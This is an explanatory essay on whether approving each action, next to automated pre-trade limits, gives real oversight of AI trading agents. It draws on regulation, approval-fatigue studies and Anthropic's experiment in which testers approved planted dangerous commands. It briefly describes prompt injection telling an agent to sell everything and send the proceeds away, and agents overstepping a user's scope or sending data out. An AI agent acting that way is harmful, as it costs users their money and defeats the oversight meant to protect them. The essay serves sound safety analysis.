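# Whether approving each action gives real oversight of AI agents acting in markets

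## Approval gates, pre-trade limits and the agents they apply to

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a user by choosing and taking actions itself. In financial markets, an agent can buy and sell shares, move cryptocurrency or pay with a card. If it makes a mistake, the loss may be final before anyone notices. People who build, use and regulate agents therefore want a way to stop a bad action before it takes effect.

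Two common safeguards are approval gates and pre-trade limits. An approval gate holds an agent's proposed action until a human accepts or rejects it. For example, the agent displays "buy 25 shares of XYZ" and waits for the user to tap yes. A pre-trade limit is an automated check that an order must pass before it reaches a market. For example, a broker's system rejects any order above $1,000, whoever sent it. Approval gates are most familiar from coding agents, which ask permission before they run a command. Pre-trade limits come from algorithmic trading, where the rules headed *Resilience of Trading Systems* require firms to automatically block orders that threaten their own risk thresholds.

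Regulators have raised both human approval and limits on what agents may do, without choosing between them. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, listed first among the risks of agents that they may act without human approval. It suggested that firms consider where to place a human in the loop and how to restrict what an agent may do. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, was more doubtful about human approval, saying that relying on a human for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". In June 2026, she reported that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and that shoppers mostly took recommendations from agents but made the payments themselves. Products that go further are now on sale, and by late July US lawmakers were questioning the securities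 regulator about Robinhood's AI trading tools, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

### The path of an order

FINRA's *How Online Stock Trading Works* gives the example of a customer who buys 25 shares of a listed company, XYZ Inc., at $10 each. An agent could make the same purchase for a user who has told it to invest about $250 in XYZ. It looks up the price, decides on 25 shares and composes an order to buy them at no more than, say, $10.10 each. An approval gate belongs at this point, before the order leaves the agent's software. The software holds the order, shows it to the user and sends it only if the user approves. The software can also check the order automatically at this point, for instance by comparing its cost with a cap the user set earlier.

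The brokerage firm checks the submitted order against legal and compliance obligations and its own policies, then decides how to execute it. Software usually does all of this, according to FINRA's *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025). The firm may fill the order itself or send it to an exchange, an alternative trading system (a venue that matches buyers and sellers outside the exchanges) or a wholesale broker-dealer, which may sell the shares from its own inventory. After the trade executes, the customer receives a confirmation, and a clearing firm has one business day to match the two sides and settle.

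Little of this process leaves time for a person to intervene. Kiplinger's *How a Stock Trade Actually Works* (2021) reports that at the broker Schwab, a market order, which trades at once at the best available price, took an average of 0.08 seconds from submission to validated execution. A customer could still cancel an order that is waiting for a better price, but the last realistic moment for a human decision on a market order is before submission. The confirmation comes too late to give the user control. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes a request made after an irreversible action as a notification, which leaves the human with no control. The user can sell the 25 shares, but only at whatever price the market then offers.

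FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, places the same automated control, a maximum order size, at three points on an order's path. The trader's own system applies it to stay within the trader's risk tolerance. The broker applies it to hold the customer to limits set in an earlier risk review. The exchange applies it as a second line of defence against orders big enough to distort prices. FIA also recommends that systems refuse an order if nobody has set a size limit for that instrument. Wiener Börse's *Pre trade controls*, from the Vienna stock exchange, describes automatic checks on the price, volume and value of every order before it enters the order book. A further control, the kill function, cancels all of a trader's or algorithm's open orders at once. FIA treats it as a last resort, and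 it cannot undo trades that have already happened.

An AI agent that holds the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet can transfer funds without going through a broker. The only checks are those built into the agent's software or the wallet.

### Hard blocks, soft blocks and the approval prompt

Many limits apply to notional value, the total money value of an order or a basket of orders. Share count alone is a poor guide to this value, since 25 shares cost $250 at $10 each but $25,000 at $1,000 each. The FIX Trading Community, which maintains a standard message format for trading, therefore lists a notional value check separately from checks on price and quantity.

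Pre-trade checks differ in whether the person trading can override them. A hard block is a limit that stops an order and that the person trading cannot override. Suppose the agent mistakenly orders 2,500 shares of XYZ instead of 25, bringing the notional value to $25,000. The broker's $1,000 cap blocks the order, and the user cannot send it through. A soft block is a warning that stops an order until the person trading chooses to override it. For example, at $500 the screen shows "this order is larger than usual", and the user can choose to continue.

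Under the European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA's) *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), traders should be unable to bypass a hard block, either directly by changing its settings or indirectly by splitting the order into smaller pieces. If a trader split an order into 25 orders of 100 shares, for example, each would be worth $1,000 and would pass the cap. ESMA therefore expects firms to check both the parent order (the large original) and its child orders (the pieces), and to keep a running total. A firm can change the limit, but only after a review that involves its risk and compliance staff.

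By this standard an approval prompt is a kind of soft block, because it holds the order briefly until the person trading releases it. ESMA's example of a mechanism that does not qualify as a hard block is one that temporarily stops an order but that a trader or trading desk can override.

If anything, a prompt on every action is a weak soft block. ESMA's soft block triggers when an order approaches a limit, so a trader who sees the warning knows that something is unusual. A prompt that appears for every order looks the same for 25 shares as for 2,500, and the user has to find the difference in the text. ESMA also recommends that an override take some effort, such as retyping the order's details, whereas many approval prompts need one tap. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users approve prompt after prompt to keep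 the agent working and stop paying close attention. Approval fatigue ends in rubber-stamping, or approval without examination, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts for case-by-case approval once volume rises.

The prompt has one advantage over any numerical limit. If the agent buys $250 of stock in the wrong company, the order breaks no cap on size or price, and only a reviewer who knows what the user meant can see the mistake.

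Designers can combine human approval with automatic blocks. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, define the approval gate as a sorting procedure with three stages. Deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a human reviews the rest. The rules sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. The human therefore sees fewer requests, each with some reason for review. Huang and Zhou do not think this is enough, because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together. They describe a separate pattern, nested containment, which uses rate limits and budget caps to bound the total damage.

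### How an agent differs from a trading algorithm

Pre-trade limits were developed for conventional algorithms, which typically split a large order into pieces and spread them over the day. ESMA's broad definition of an algorithm covers any set of computer instructions that determines at least one feature of an order on its own, such as the timing, price or quantity. An AI agent that picks the quantity of an order meets this definition. The rules on algorithmic trading therefore apply even if a human authorises each order, because the computer still chose the quantity.

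Yet an agent can fail in ways that a conventional algorithm, whose rules people write in advance, cannot. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert's FINRA post on what brokerage firms are trying out, describes agents that plan and act without predefined rules, and conversational agents that work out what a user intends from ordinary language. A request such as "Put some of my savings into something safe" leaves the agent to choose the asset, amount and timing. The agent may produce a well-formed order that the user never wanted, which is one form of the risk that FINRA describes as an agent acting beyond the user's intended scope and authority.

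The agent also chooses its own steps. To carry out that instruction, it might read the news, check a balance, sell one fund, move cash between accounts and buy another. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the sequences beforehand, since flexibility is the purpose of the design. This weakens the testing that trading firms rely on heavily, both before they deploy an algorithm and after each material change. Some consequential steps, such as the cash transfer, are also not orders, so they do not go through an exchange's checks.

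Agents built on language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants a command in text the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The model takes in instructions and information through the same channel, so it may treat the planted text as an instruction to sell everything and send the proceeds elsewhere. A false price can mislead a conventional algorithm, but it cannot give the algorithm a new goal.

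The boundary between AI and traditional trading algorithms is blurring. ESMA notes that some market participants use generative AI and other advanced models to produce trading signals, on which traditional algorithms then act, often with no human intervention. FIA holds that its practices apply to AI as they do to older technology. This is plausible for checks on the order itself, because an order for 2,500 shares is too big whatever produced it. Setting the limit is harder, because firms base limits on a strategy's usual activity, and an agent that takes on a new task each day may have none.

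### A test of real oversight

A control, whether a human reviewer or an automated limit, gives real oversight if it can keep up with the agent's speed and volume and changes what happens when the agent is wrong. A reviewer who can carefully examine ten orders a day may provide real oversight of an agent that places ten a day, but cannot do so for one that places a thousand. A $1 million order cap on an account that holds $5,000 also gives no real oversight, because the account can't pay for an order large enough to reach the cap.

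Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the fullest analysis of the human side in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a person achieves this only under four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference. They call a stop button that does not work a pseudo-option, and in a market, a reject button on a trade that has already gone through would be another. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough to see that something is wrong and to decide what to do about it. The third is self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive, and a dull job can wear this away in a normal person. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. A user who approves an agent's trades may not meet this condition, even without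 any ill will, because the same user wants the trades done.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats approval as largely a formality where the reviewer lacks usable evidence, time, authority or a way to change the outcome. Reviewers often lack time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts finance among the fields where a human in the loop matters because errors do significant harm, but adds that the arrangement is often impractical, in some cases because decisions come too quickly.

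These conditions describe what a reviewer needs, but whether the reviewer succeeds has to be measured. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes measuring detection, quality of intervention, time, mental load and recovery, rather than the presence of an approval button.

Approval can serve two other purposes, neither of which requires it to pass the test. The first is to record consent. A tap on "approve" is evidence that the user authorised the payment, which is useful to a broker or card company in a dispute, and the record looks the same whether or not the user read the request. The second is to settle who bears the loss. Breeden lists consent and liability as separate problems for regulators of agent payments, and Sterz and colleagues treat accountability and liability as objectives separate from reducing risk. In a case described in Finder's *What happens to your money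 if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), an AI trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. According to Finder, responsibility for such errors falls on users, which settles who bears the loss but would not have stopped the transfer.

Blame does have some influence on control. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to answer for their decisions may pay closer attention, but may also hesitate to overrule a system if they must then justify it in a report. On their definition, a person is morally responsible only with causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Requiring approval therefore does little to shift moral blame to a user who never had a fair chance to spot the error, regardless of the terms of service. Sterz and colleagues caution against reading this as a legal standard.

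### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether either safeguard passes the test, but each has limits. Theorists can calculate how many requests a person could check in a given time, but only from assumptions about attention and error. Controlled experiments can measure a catch rate, the share of harmful requests that a reviewer stops, because the experimenter knows which requests were harmful, but the participants usually risk none of their own money. Logs and incident reports from deployed agents come from real work, but an approval log doesn't show which requests the user read, and few people report an accident that a control prevented.

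Rules for trading firms set out in detail the limits regulators consider necessary, but provide much less information about how often those limits work. Investigations of trading disasters can trace a failure minute by minute, but they cover only a handful of firms on their worst days. Product documents describe the controls customers can switch on, but not how customers behave once they have them.

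The evidence is also hard to apply to private traders who use agents. Much of the recent evidence that Mitchell and colleagues gather on the oversight of agents comes from programmers, who can often run a test or restore an earlier version of a file, whereas a trader cannot restore an earlier price. The evidence on limits comes mostly from firms with professional traders and independent risk departments, which a private person with an agent and a brokerage account does not have. Even on the narrower question of whether humans can supervise automated systems, Sterz and colleagues found that operators caught the machine's errors in some studies and overlooked them in others.

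## Theory: how much a human approver can check

A person has limited time to read orders carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses this limit as an inequality for patent offices, courts and scientific journals: the number of items, multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs, must not exceed the reviewer time available. When it does, reviewers either skip some items or read each one less thoroughly, and either way they catch a smaller share of the problems. Naito cites patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

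Naito offers the inequality as a hypothesis and gives no measured values for human capacity. It fits a private trader, except that a user can tell an agent to trade less, while a patent office can't choose how many applications arrive. The load exceeds the user's capacity only if the user wants more trades than one person can read, which may well be the reason for using an agent. Adding reviewers mostly delays the overload. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years.

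### How more requests can mean less safety

A reviewer's attention is limited as well as their time, because it fades with use. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares two guards for the same coding agent, where a guard is the software that decides which actions to hold for a human. One guard escalates five actions a day to its reviewer and the other escalates five hundred. The first is safer, though most people would pick the second. A reviewer with five requests reads each one, but by the three-hundredth routine request a reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a malicious action late in the stream gets through.

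In Turan's model, the guard gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those that reach a threshold. A dangerous action can get through because the guard never asks about it or because the reviewer approves it. Turan assumes that the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C requests. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points per request until it reaches a floor of 20%. For the nth request:

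reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Under these assumptions, escalating everything is not the best policy. Suppose the reviewer is already past capacity and the guard escalates one more routine request, which has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. Reviewing that request adds at most 0.005 expected catches, but it lowers the reviewer's reliability on later requests by two percentage points. If one dangerous action is still to come before reliability reaches its floor, the lower reliability means 0.02 fewer expected catches, four times the maximum gain. As the guard escalates more, safety therefore rises at first and then falls, which Turan calls an inverted U.

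Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, chosen to include many hard cases. With a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy escalated 72% and let 22% through, while escalating everything let 39% through.

These figures describe a simulated reviewer, and Turan says the inverted U follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated expert improves while warming up and then declines along an S-shaped curve. A different curve would change the best escalation rate, and if the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would catch the most. The test set is also very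 unlike a day's trading, because Turan labelled two-thirds of the actions as needing approval or a block. Turan restricts the model to subjective judgements and excludes fields such as bank fraud, where the truth eventually comes out. Checking an order can involve both facts, such as whether it exceeds $1,000, and judgements, such as whether it suits the user.

The comparison of five with five hundred also depends on whether the guard that escalates five actions picks the right five. With a capacity of 25, Turan's formula implies that the tired reviewer of 500 requests still catches about 27% of dangerous actions scattered at random among them. The selective guard is safer only if it escalates the dangerous action more often than that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites one result in which targeted escalation raised the rate of true detections by about 15% over blanket review,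 but warns that the gain may not hold at other settings.

### An agent that proposes 400 orders a day

Suppose an agent proposes 400 orders a day, 2 of them harmful. Careful reading, at 45 seconds per order, takes the user 5 hours. A glance at each, at 3 seconds, takes 20 minutes. The expected number of harmful orders that pass is 2 × (1 − catch rate):

| Catch rate | Harmful orders passed per day | Passed in 20 trading days | Chance that at least one passes on a given day |
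|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1 | 2 | 10% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 10 | 44% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 20 | 75% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 32 | 96% |

The last column assumes that the reviewer's chance of catching one harmful order does not depend on whether they catch the other. The catch rates are illustrative, and the next section covers experiments that measured real ones. For comparison, Turan's simulated reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch about 29% of harmful orders placed at random among the 400, and so would let 1.4 through each day.

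Even a 95% catch rate may not be enough. Missing two harmful orders a month is tolerable if each loses $20, but not if either could empty the account. The catch rate reflects only how often the reviewer misses a harmful order, so the loss from each miss has to be limited some other way.

A user with half an hour a day can read 40 of the 400 orders carefully. If the agent's software picks those 40 at random, they will include an average of 0.2 of the day's two harmful orders, and the other 1.8 will pass unread. If the software reliably includes both harmful orders in the 40, a careful reader may catch nearly all of them. The number caught then depends at least as much on the software's selection as on the human.

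Harmful orders are also rare in this example, which makes them harder to catch. Psychologists have studied rare targets in visual search, such as weapons in X-ray images of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change.

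An approver who expects every order to be fine may do the same, and explain away an odd quantity that would have stood out in a riskier batch. The comparison is loose, because finding a shape in an image differs from judging an order. The shift may be smaller for approvers, since it was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and approvers seldom get such feedback. But it could also be larger than the studies found, since few of them tested targets rarer than 1%, and 2 in 400 is 0.5%.

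### Why a high approval rate proves little

A log showing that a user approved 97% of an agent's requests is not enough to tell whether the user checked them or rubber-stamped them. If 30 of 1,000 requests are bad, a perfect reviewer rejects exactly those 30 and approves 97%. A user who rejects 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but catches, on average, fewer than one of the bad ones. In the 400-order example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%.

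The approval rate depends on the share of bad requests, the catch rate and the share of good requests that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Working out any one of these from the approval rate requires knowing the other two. Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about prescriptions. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, only 28 of 382 reviewed alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, so a doctor would usually have been right to dismiss one. The study focused on types of alert that doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts may be higher.

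Approval records alone are poor evidence of trust. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

Planted test requests give the most direct evidence of how well an approver checks, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends doing so at the reviewer's normal workload. Five planted requests are enough to expose a reviewer who approves everything, since one who catches 90% of bad requests would miss all five only once in 100,000 tries. Distinguishing a 95% catch rate from an 85% one takes far more requests. In a market, the software must also prevent a planted order from executing if the user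 approves it.

Planting faulty orders to test a user can change which faults the user catches. Airports monitor screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that a similar method helped students find rare letters, but mainly letters that resembled the planted ones. If the same holds for orders, planting oversized orders might help a user catch other oversized orders but do little to help them catch orders that name the wrong company. The user's catch rate for one kind of planted error would then overstate their catch rate for other kinds.

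Time per decision is easier to collect. A user who approves 400 orders in 20 minutes can't have read them carefully. Mitchell and colleagues treat it as a warning sign if review time falls while the approval rate stays constant, or if complex actions take no longer to review than simple ones. Long review times are less informative, since the user may have been away from the phone.

Comparing rejection rates across risk levels also helps show whether a reviewer can tell good requests from bad ones. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 requests are high-risk and contain 25 of the 30 bad ones. A perfect reviewer rejects 25% of the high-risk requests and under 1% of the rest, while the user who rejects at random rejects about 3% of each. This check works only if someone other than the reviewer rates the risk.

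### What even a careful reviewer of single orders misses

A user could carefully approve forty reasonable-looking $2,500 orders for one stock without ever deciding to hold $100,000 of it. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. If it makes three $90 purchases in a day, each is within the first limit, but together they exceed the second. Checking each purchase more accurately can't fix this, because no single purchase contains the total. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes the same gap in rules that authorise one transaction at a time. Regulators' rules on parent and child orders address this gap for trading firms.

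Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated how large the overshoot can get. A company willing to risk $250,000 in total had fifty purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000. A price alert made buying attractive to all of them at once. Every purchase passed its own check, yet the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its limit. With 1,000 agents and the same limit, it reached 48 times. A shared budget, which set aside room for each purchase before allowing it, kept the company within its limit in all 300 runs. The checks in the simulation were automatic, but a human who sees one order at a time can't see the total exposure either. Ten agents stayed within the limit even without the shared budget, so a user with one slow agent may never have this problem.

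How actions are linked can matter as much as what they add up to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

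Orders can depend on each other. For example, an agent might propose buying a stock and an option that limits the loss if the stock falls. A user who approves the first order but rejects the second as unnecessary ends up with more risk than the agent proposed.

Prices also move while a request waits for approval. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent that ran on a practice account with live market prices. The agent noted approval delays of roughly 20 to 120 minutes, long enough for volatile stocks to move back past the price that had triggered the order. A sale meant for a price above $1,050 went through at $1,038, and a purchase meant for a price below $1,030 went through at $1,034. These gaps are about 1% or less, but could be much larger on a turbulent day.

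Some of the delay comes before the human sees the order. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that TradingAgents, a widely used framework for building AI trading agents, takes over four minutes to reach a decision. Careful review adds to the delay. If 40 orders arrive together and each takes 45 seconds to review, the last waits half an hour for approval. A maximum price on a purchase protects the user from overpaying if the price rises in the meantime, but the order may then never execute.

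### Automation bias and loss of skill

Fatigue builds up over a session, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect the first request of the day. Mitchell and colleagues discuss it alongside anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. An approval prompt shows the agent's decision first. The user sees "buy 25 shares of XYZ" and looks for a reason to object, without first asking what would be worth buying. People also mistake fluent writing or citations for signs of accuracy. Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is therefore optimistic, as Turan acknowledges.

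An approver's skill can fade over time. Mitchell and colleagues draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. An investor who stops reading company accounts because the agent reads them will gradually lose knowledge needed to judge the agent's orders, and a beginner may never acquire it. Mitchell and colleagues describe the evidence that AI agents have this effect as still emerging, and much of it comes from tasks such as programming and essay writing.

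They also warn of a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train agents, tired users will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next reviewer's job harder.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. This makes overseeing an agent harder, but it does not show that practice can't help.

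### Better prompts and fewer of them

Defenders of human approval can reply that most of these faults come from the interface and the number of requests, not from asking a human. A prompt could show the running total, the linked orders and the current price. AllPath's approval screen already shows the live price and how far it has moved since the trigger. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in the products it surveyed show a raw command on a single line.

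Some evidence suggests that more detailed prompts help. Hossain and colleagues found fewer unsafe approvals when the prompt stated an action's combined effect and linked it to the earlier steps than when the prompt was bare. But the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At that pace, 400 requests would take 3.7 hours instead of 1.8, so an approver with limited attention could check fewer of them. Attackers can also make a harmful request look harmless.

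Designers therefore also need to reduce the number of requests. They can ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, or let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in its coding agent by 84%. A live order can't run in a sandbox, but a spending cap can similarly limit what unreviewed orders can lose. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum review load for each person. If requests exceed it, they suggest that the system slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. A private user can do the first two.

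AllPath gives an example of approval at low volume. Over two and a half weeks, the agent proposed six changes to its own trading strategies. All six passed the automatic checks, but the operator rejected two because they conflicted with his or her view that the rally in chip stocks was temporary. No check on size or format could have detected that conflict. The case shows that a human can add a different judgement, but it does not show that the judgement was better, because Zhang does not say whether the rejections made money.

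Mitchell and colleagues accept part of the reply. They think better tools are necessary, but that explanations can be wrong or anchor the user's judgment, and that no interface fully eliminates fatigue in a long session. Fewer requests may also leave the user with less practice, so Reid and colleagues would keep some decisions for humans to make themselves.

The reply successfully defends human approval in general, but it removes much of the case for approving every action. If software chooses which orders the user sees, any harmful order it rates as safe goes through without review. Software that can calculate a running total well enough to display it in a prompt can also block an order that would take the total over a limit.

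## Controlled experiments on people who approve requests

Anthropic, the developer of the coding agent Claude Code, found that people stopped a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, below the 20% to 95% catch rates in the 400-order example. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers rejected the command in 143 sessions.

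Anthropic also ran the same commands past its automated reviewer, a model that judges each proposed action in place of a human approver. The model stopped 937 of them, or 89%. It stopped 800 that humans had approved, while humans stopped 6 that it allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Human stopped it | Human approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
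| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, adding a human tester would have stopped only six. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. A person who saw only a few selected prompts might do better, but this experiment did not test that.

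Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, part of the decline may have another cause. People who approve without reading reach 50 prompts sooner, so they may have made up more of the testers who got that far.

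Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. They caught about 17% at that stage, which is already below the 20% minimum that Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer.

### How the design could bias the result

The study's design probably made the testers less careful than they would be in their own work. They were not working on their own projects, so their mistakes had no consequences for them. They may also have assumed that the researchers would not let them do real damage. Someone whose own files or savings are at risk has more reason to read each prompt.

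Other features of the experiment probably made people look better at catching dangerous commands than they would be in ordinary use. Testers who know they are being watched tend to take more care. The dangerous command was also blatant, and it replaced a request the agent had made, so it may have looked out of place. A harmful action that grows out of the task, such as buying the wrong class of a company's shares, would be harder to notice. Real users meet dangerous commands less often than once a session, and people tend to miss more of the things they rarely see.

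Planting only one command per person kept the testers from becoming suspicious. There were enough testers to estimate the average to within about two percentage points, but one trial per person isn't enough to tell whether some testers were more likely to notice than others. Every tester may have had a 14% chance of noticing, or one in seven may have read every prompt while the rest read none. In the second case, an investor who reads every order carefully would learn little from the average.

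Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer that outperformed the testers. It built the reviewer to block destructive and irreversible commands, so a set of clearly dangerous commands favored it. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated reviewer wrongly stopped in the experiment, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

The testers' expertise is unclear too. Anthropic's text describes them as professional testers, but a chart caption describes them as developers, as quoted in Willison's (2026) blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Even an attentive person may approve a command out of ignorance if they can't read it. Willison nevertheless accepts the main conclusion, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, and notes that the automated reviewer still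 missed 11%.

These weaknesses are unlikely to reverse the ranking on blatant commands, because people would have had to catch more than six times as many to tie. The human catch rate itself is less certain than the ranking. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, where a mistake affects real customers.

### When people expect threats

People do much better when they know that some requests are dangerous. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The game warns players about threats, which made up about 34% of the commands they saw. The average player caught 66% of the threats, almost five times the rate of Anthropic's testers. Expecting threats may not explain the whole difference,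 since the game used different commands and its players were volunteers.

About 35% of the players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players refused the agent's routine request to clear out old build files 45% of the time.

Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, but 35% of subtler commands that overstepped the agent's task, such as one to read stored passwords. The threat they missed most was a script with a harmless name, which they approved 65% of the time. The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server. A similar problem could arise if a payment agent asked to pay a familiar supplier at an account number taken from a forged email. The user could look only at the supplier's name, even with the evidence on screen.

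### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, sets in quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that.

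Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed people for longer. One experiment used brain scans and eye tracking to measure attention to security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline over the week. In a second experiment, people installed apps on their mobile devices for three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. By the end, they heeded the warnings much less.

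Earlier experiments reviewed by Vance and colleagues are closer to Anthropic's design. In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change at once. The closeness to Anthropic's 13.6% is a coincidence, but people in both experiments seem to have responded to a familiar box without reading it. A 2014 follow-up found that showing the box more often cut the share who noticed by about two-thirds, similar to Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5%. Habituation can even affect a warning the user has never seen if it looks like familiar notifications, according to *When information security depends on font size*.

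Vance and colleagues criticised such laboratory studies for showing people unrealistically many warnings in one sitting. That objection was fair when users saw security warnings only occasionally, but it is weaker when an agent asks for approval dozens of times in an afternoon.

Some of the older evidence is weaker because it did not measure habituation directly. In a 2007 experiment on online banking, most participants continued through increasingly alarming warnings, and in a 2012 study, 81% ignored a warning about a download. Just over half of those who ignored the download warning blamed their daily exposure to warnings, but the rest may have had other reasons.

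Vance and colleagues found that people heeded warnings for longer when the warnings' appearance varied, by adding a symbol, turning red, jiggling or zooming in. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from BYU Marriott School of Business, at the researchers' university, reports a 20% improvement. An agent's approval screen could turn red for an unusual order, but only if the software can recognise which orders are unusual. Varying every prompt would hold the user's attention somewhat longer but would not show the user which orders to check.

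### Missing what is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, and this includes trained radiologists and airport screeners. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which the miss rate rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Targets flashed by in older experiments on vigilance, but the effect doesn't depend on that. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that in screening tasks the image stays until the viewer moves on. An approval prompt also stays until the user moves on.

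In these experiments, however, people knew what they were searching for and still found most of the targets. Rarity alone therefore probably does not explain why Anthropic's testers missed 86%. Many of them may not have been looking for danger.

Some experiments have not found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, rarity did not raise the miss rate even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. Feedback strengthens the effect and may sometimes be necessary for it. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments on spotting road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which the effect appeared only with feedback. An agent's user might therefore not show the effect if they get no feedback on their approvals. But a trader can watch the account, and may take each uneventful order as feedback that approving it was right.

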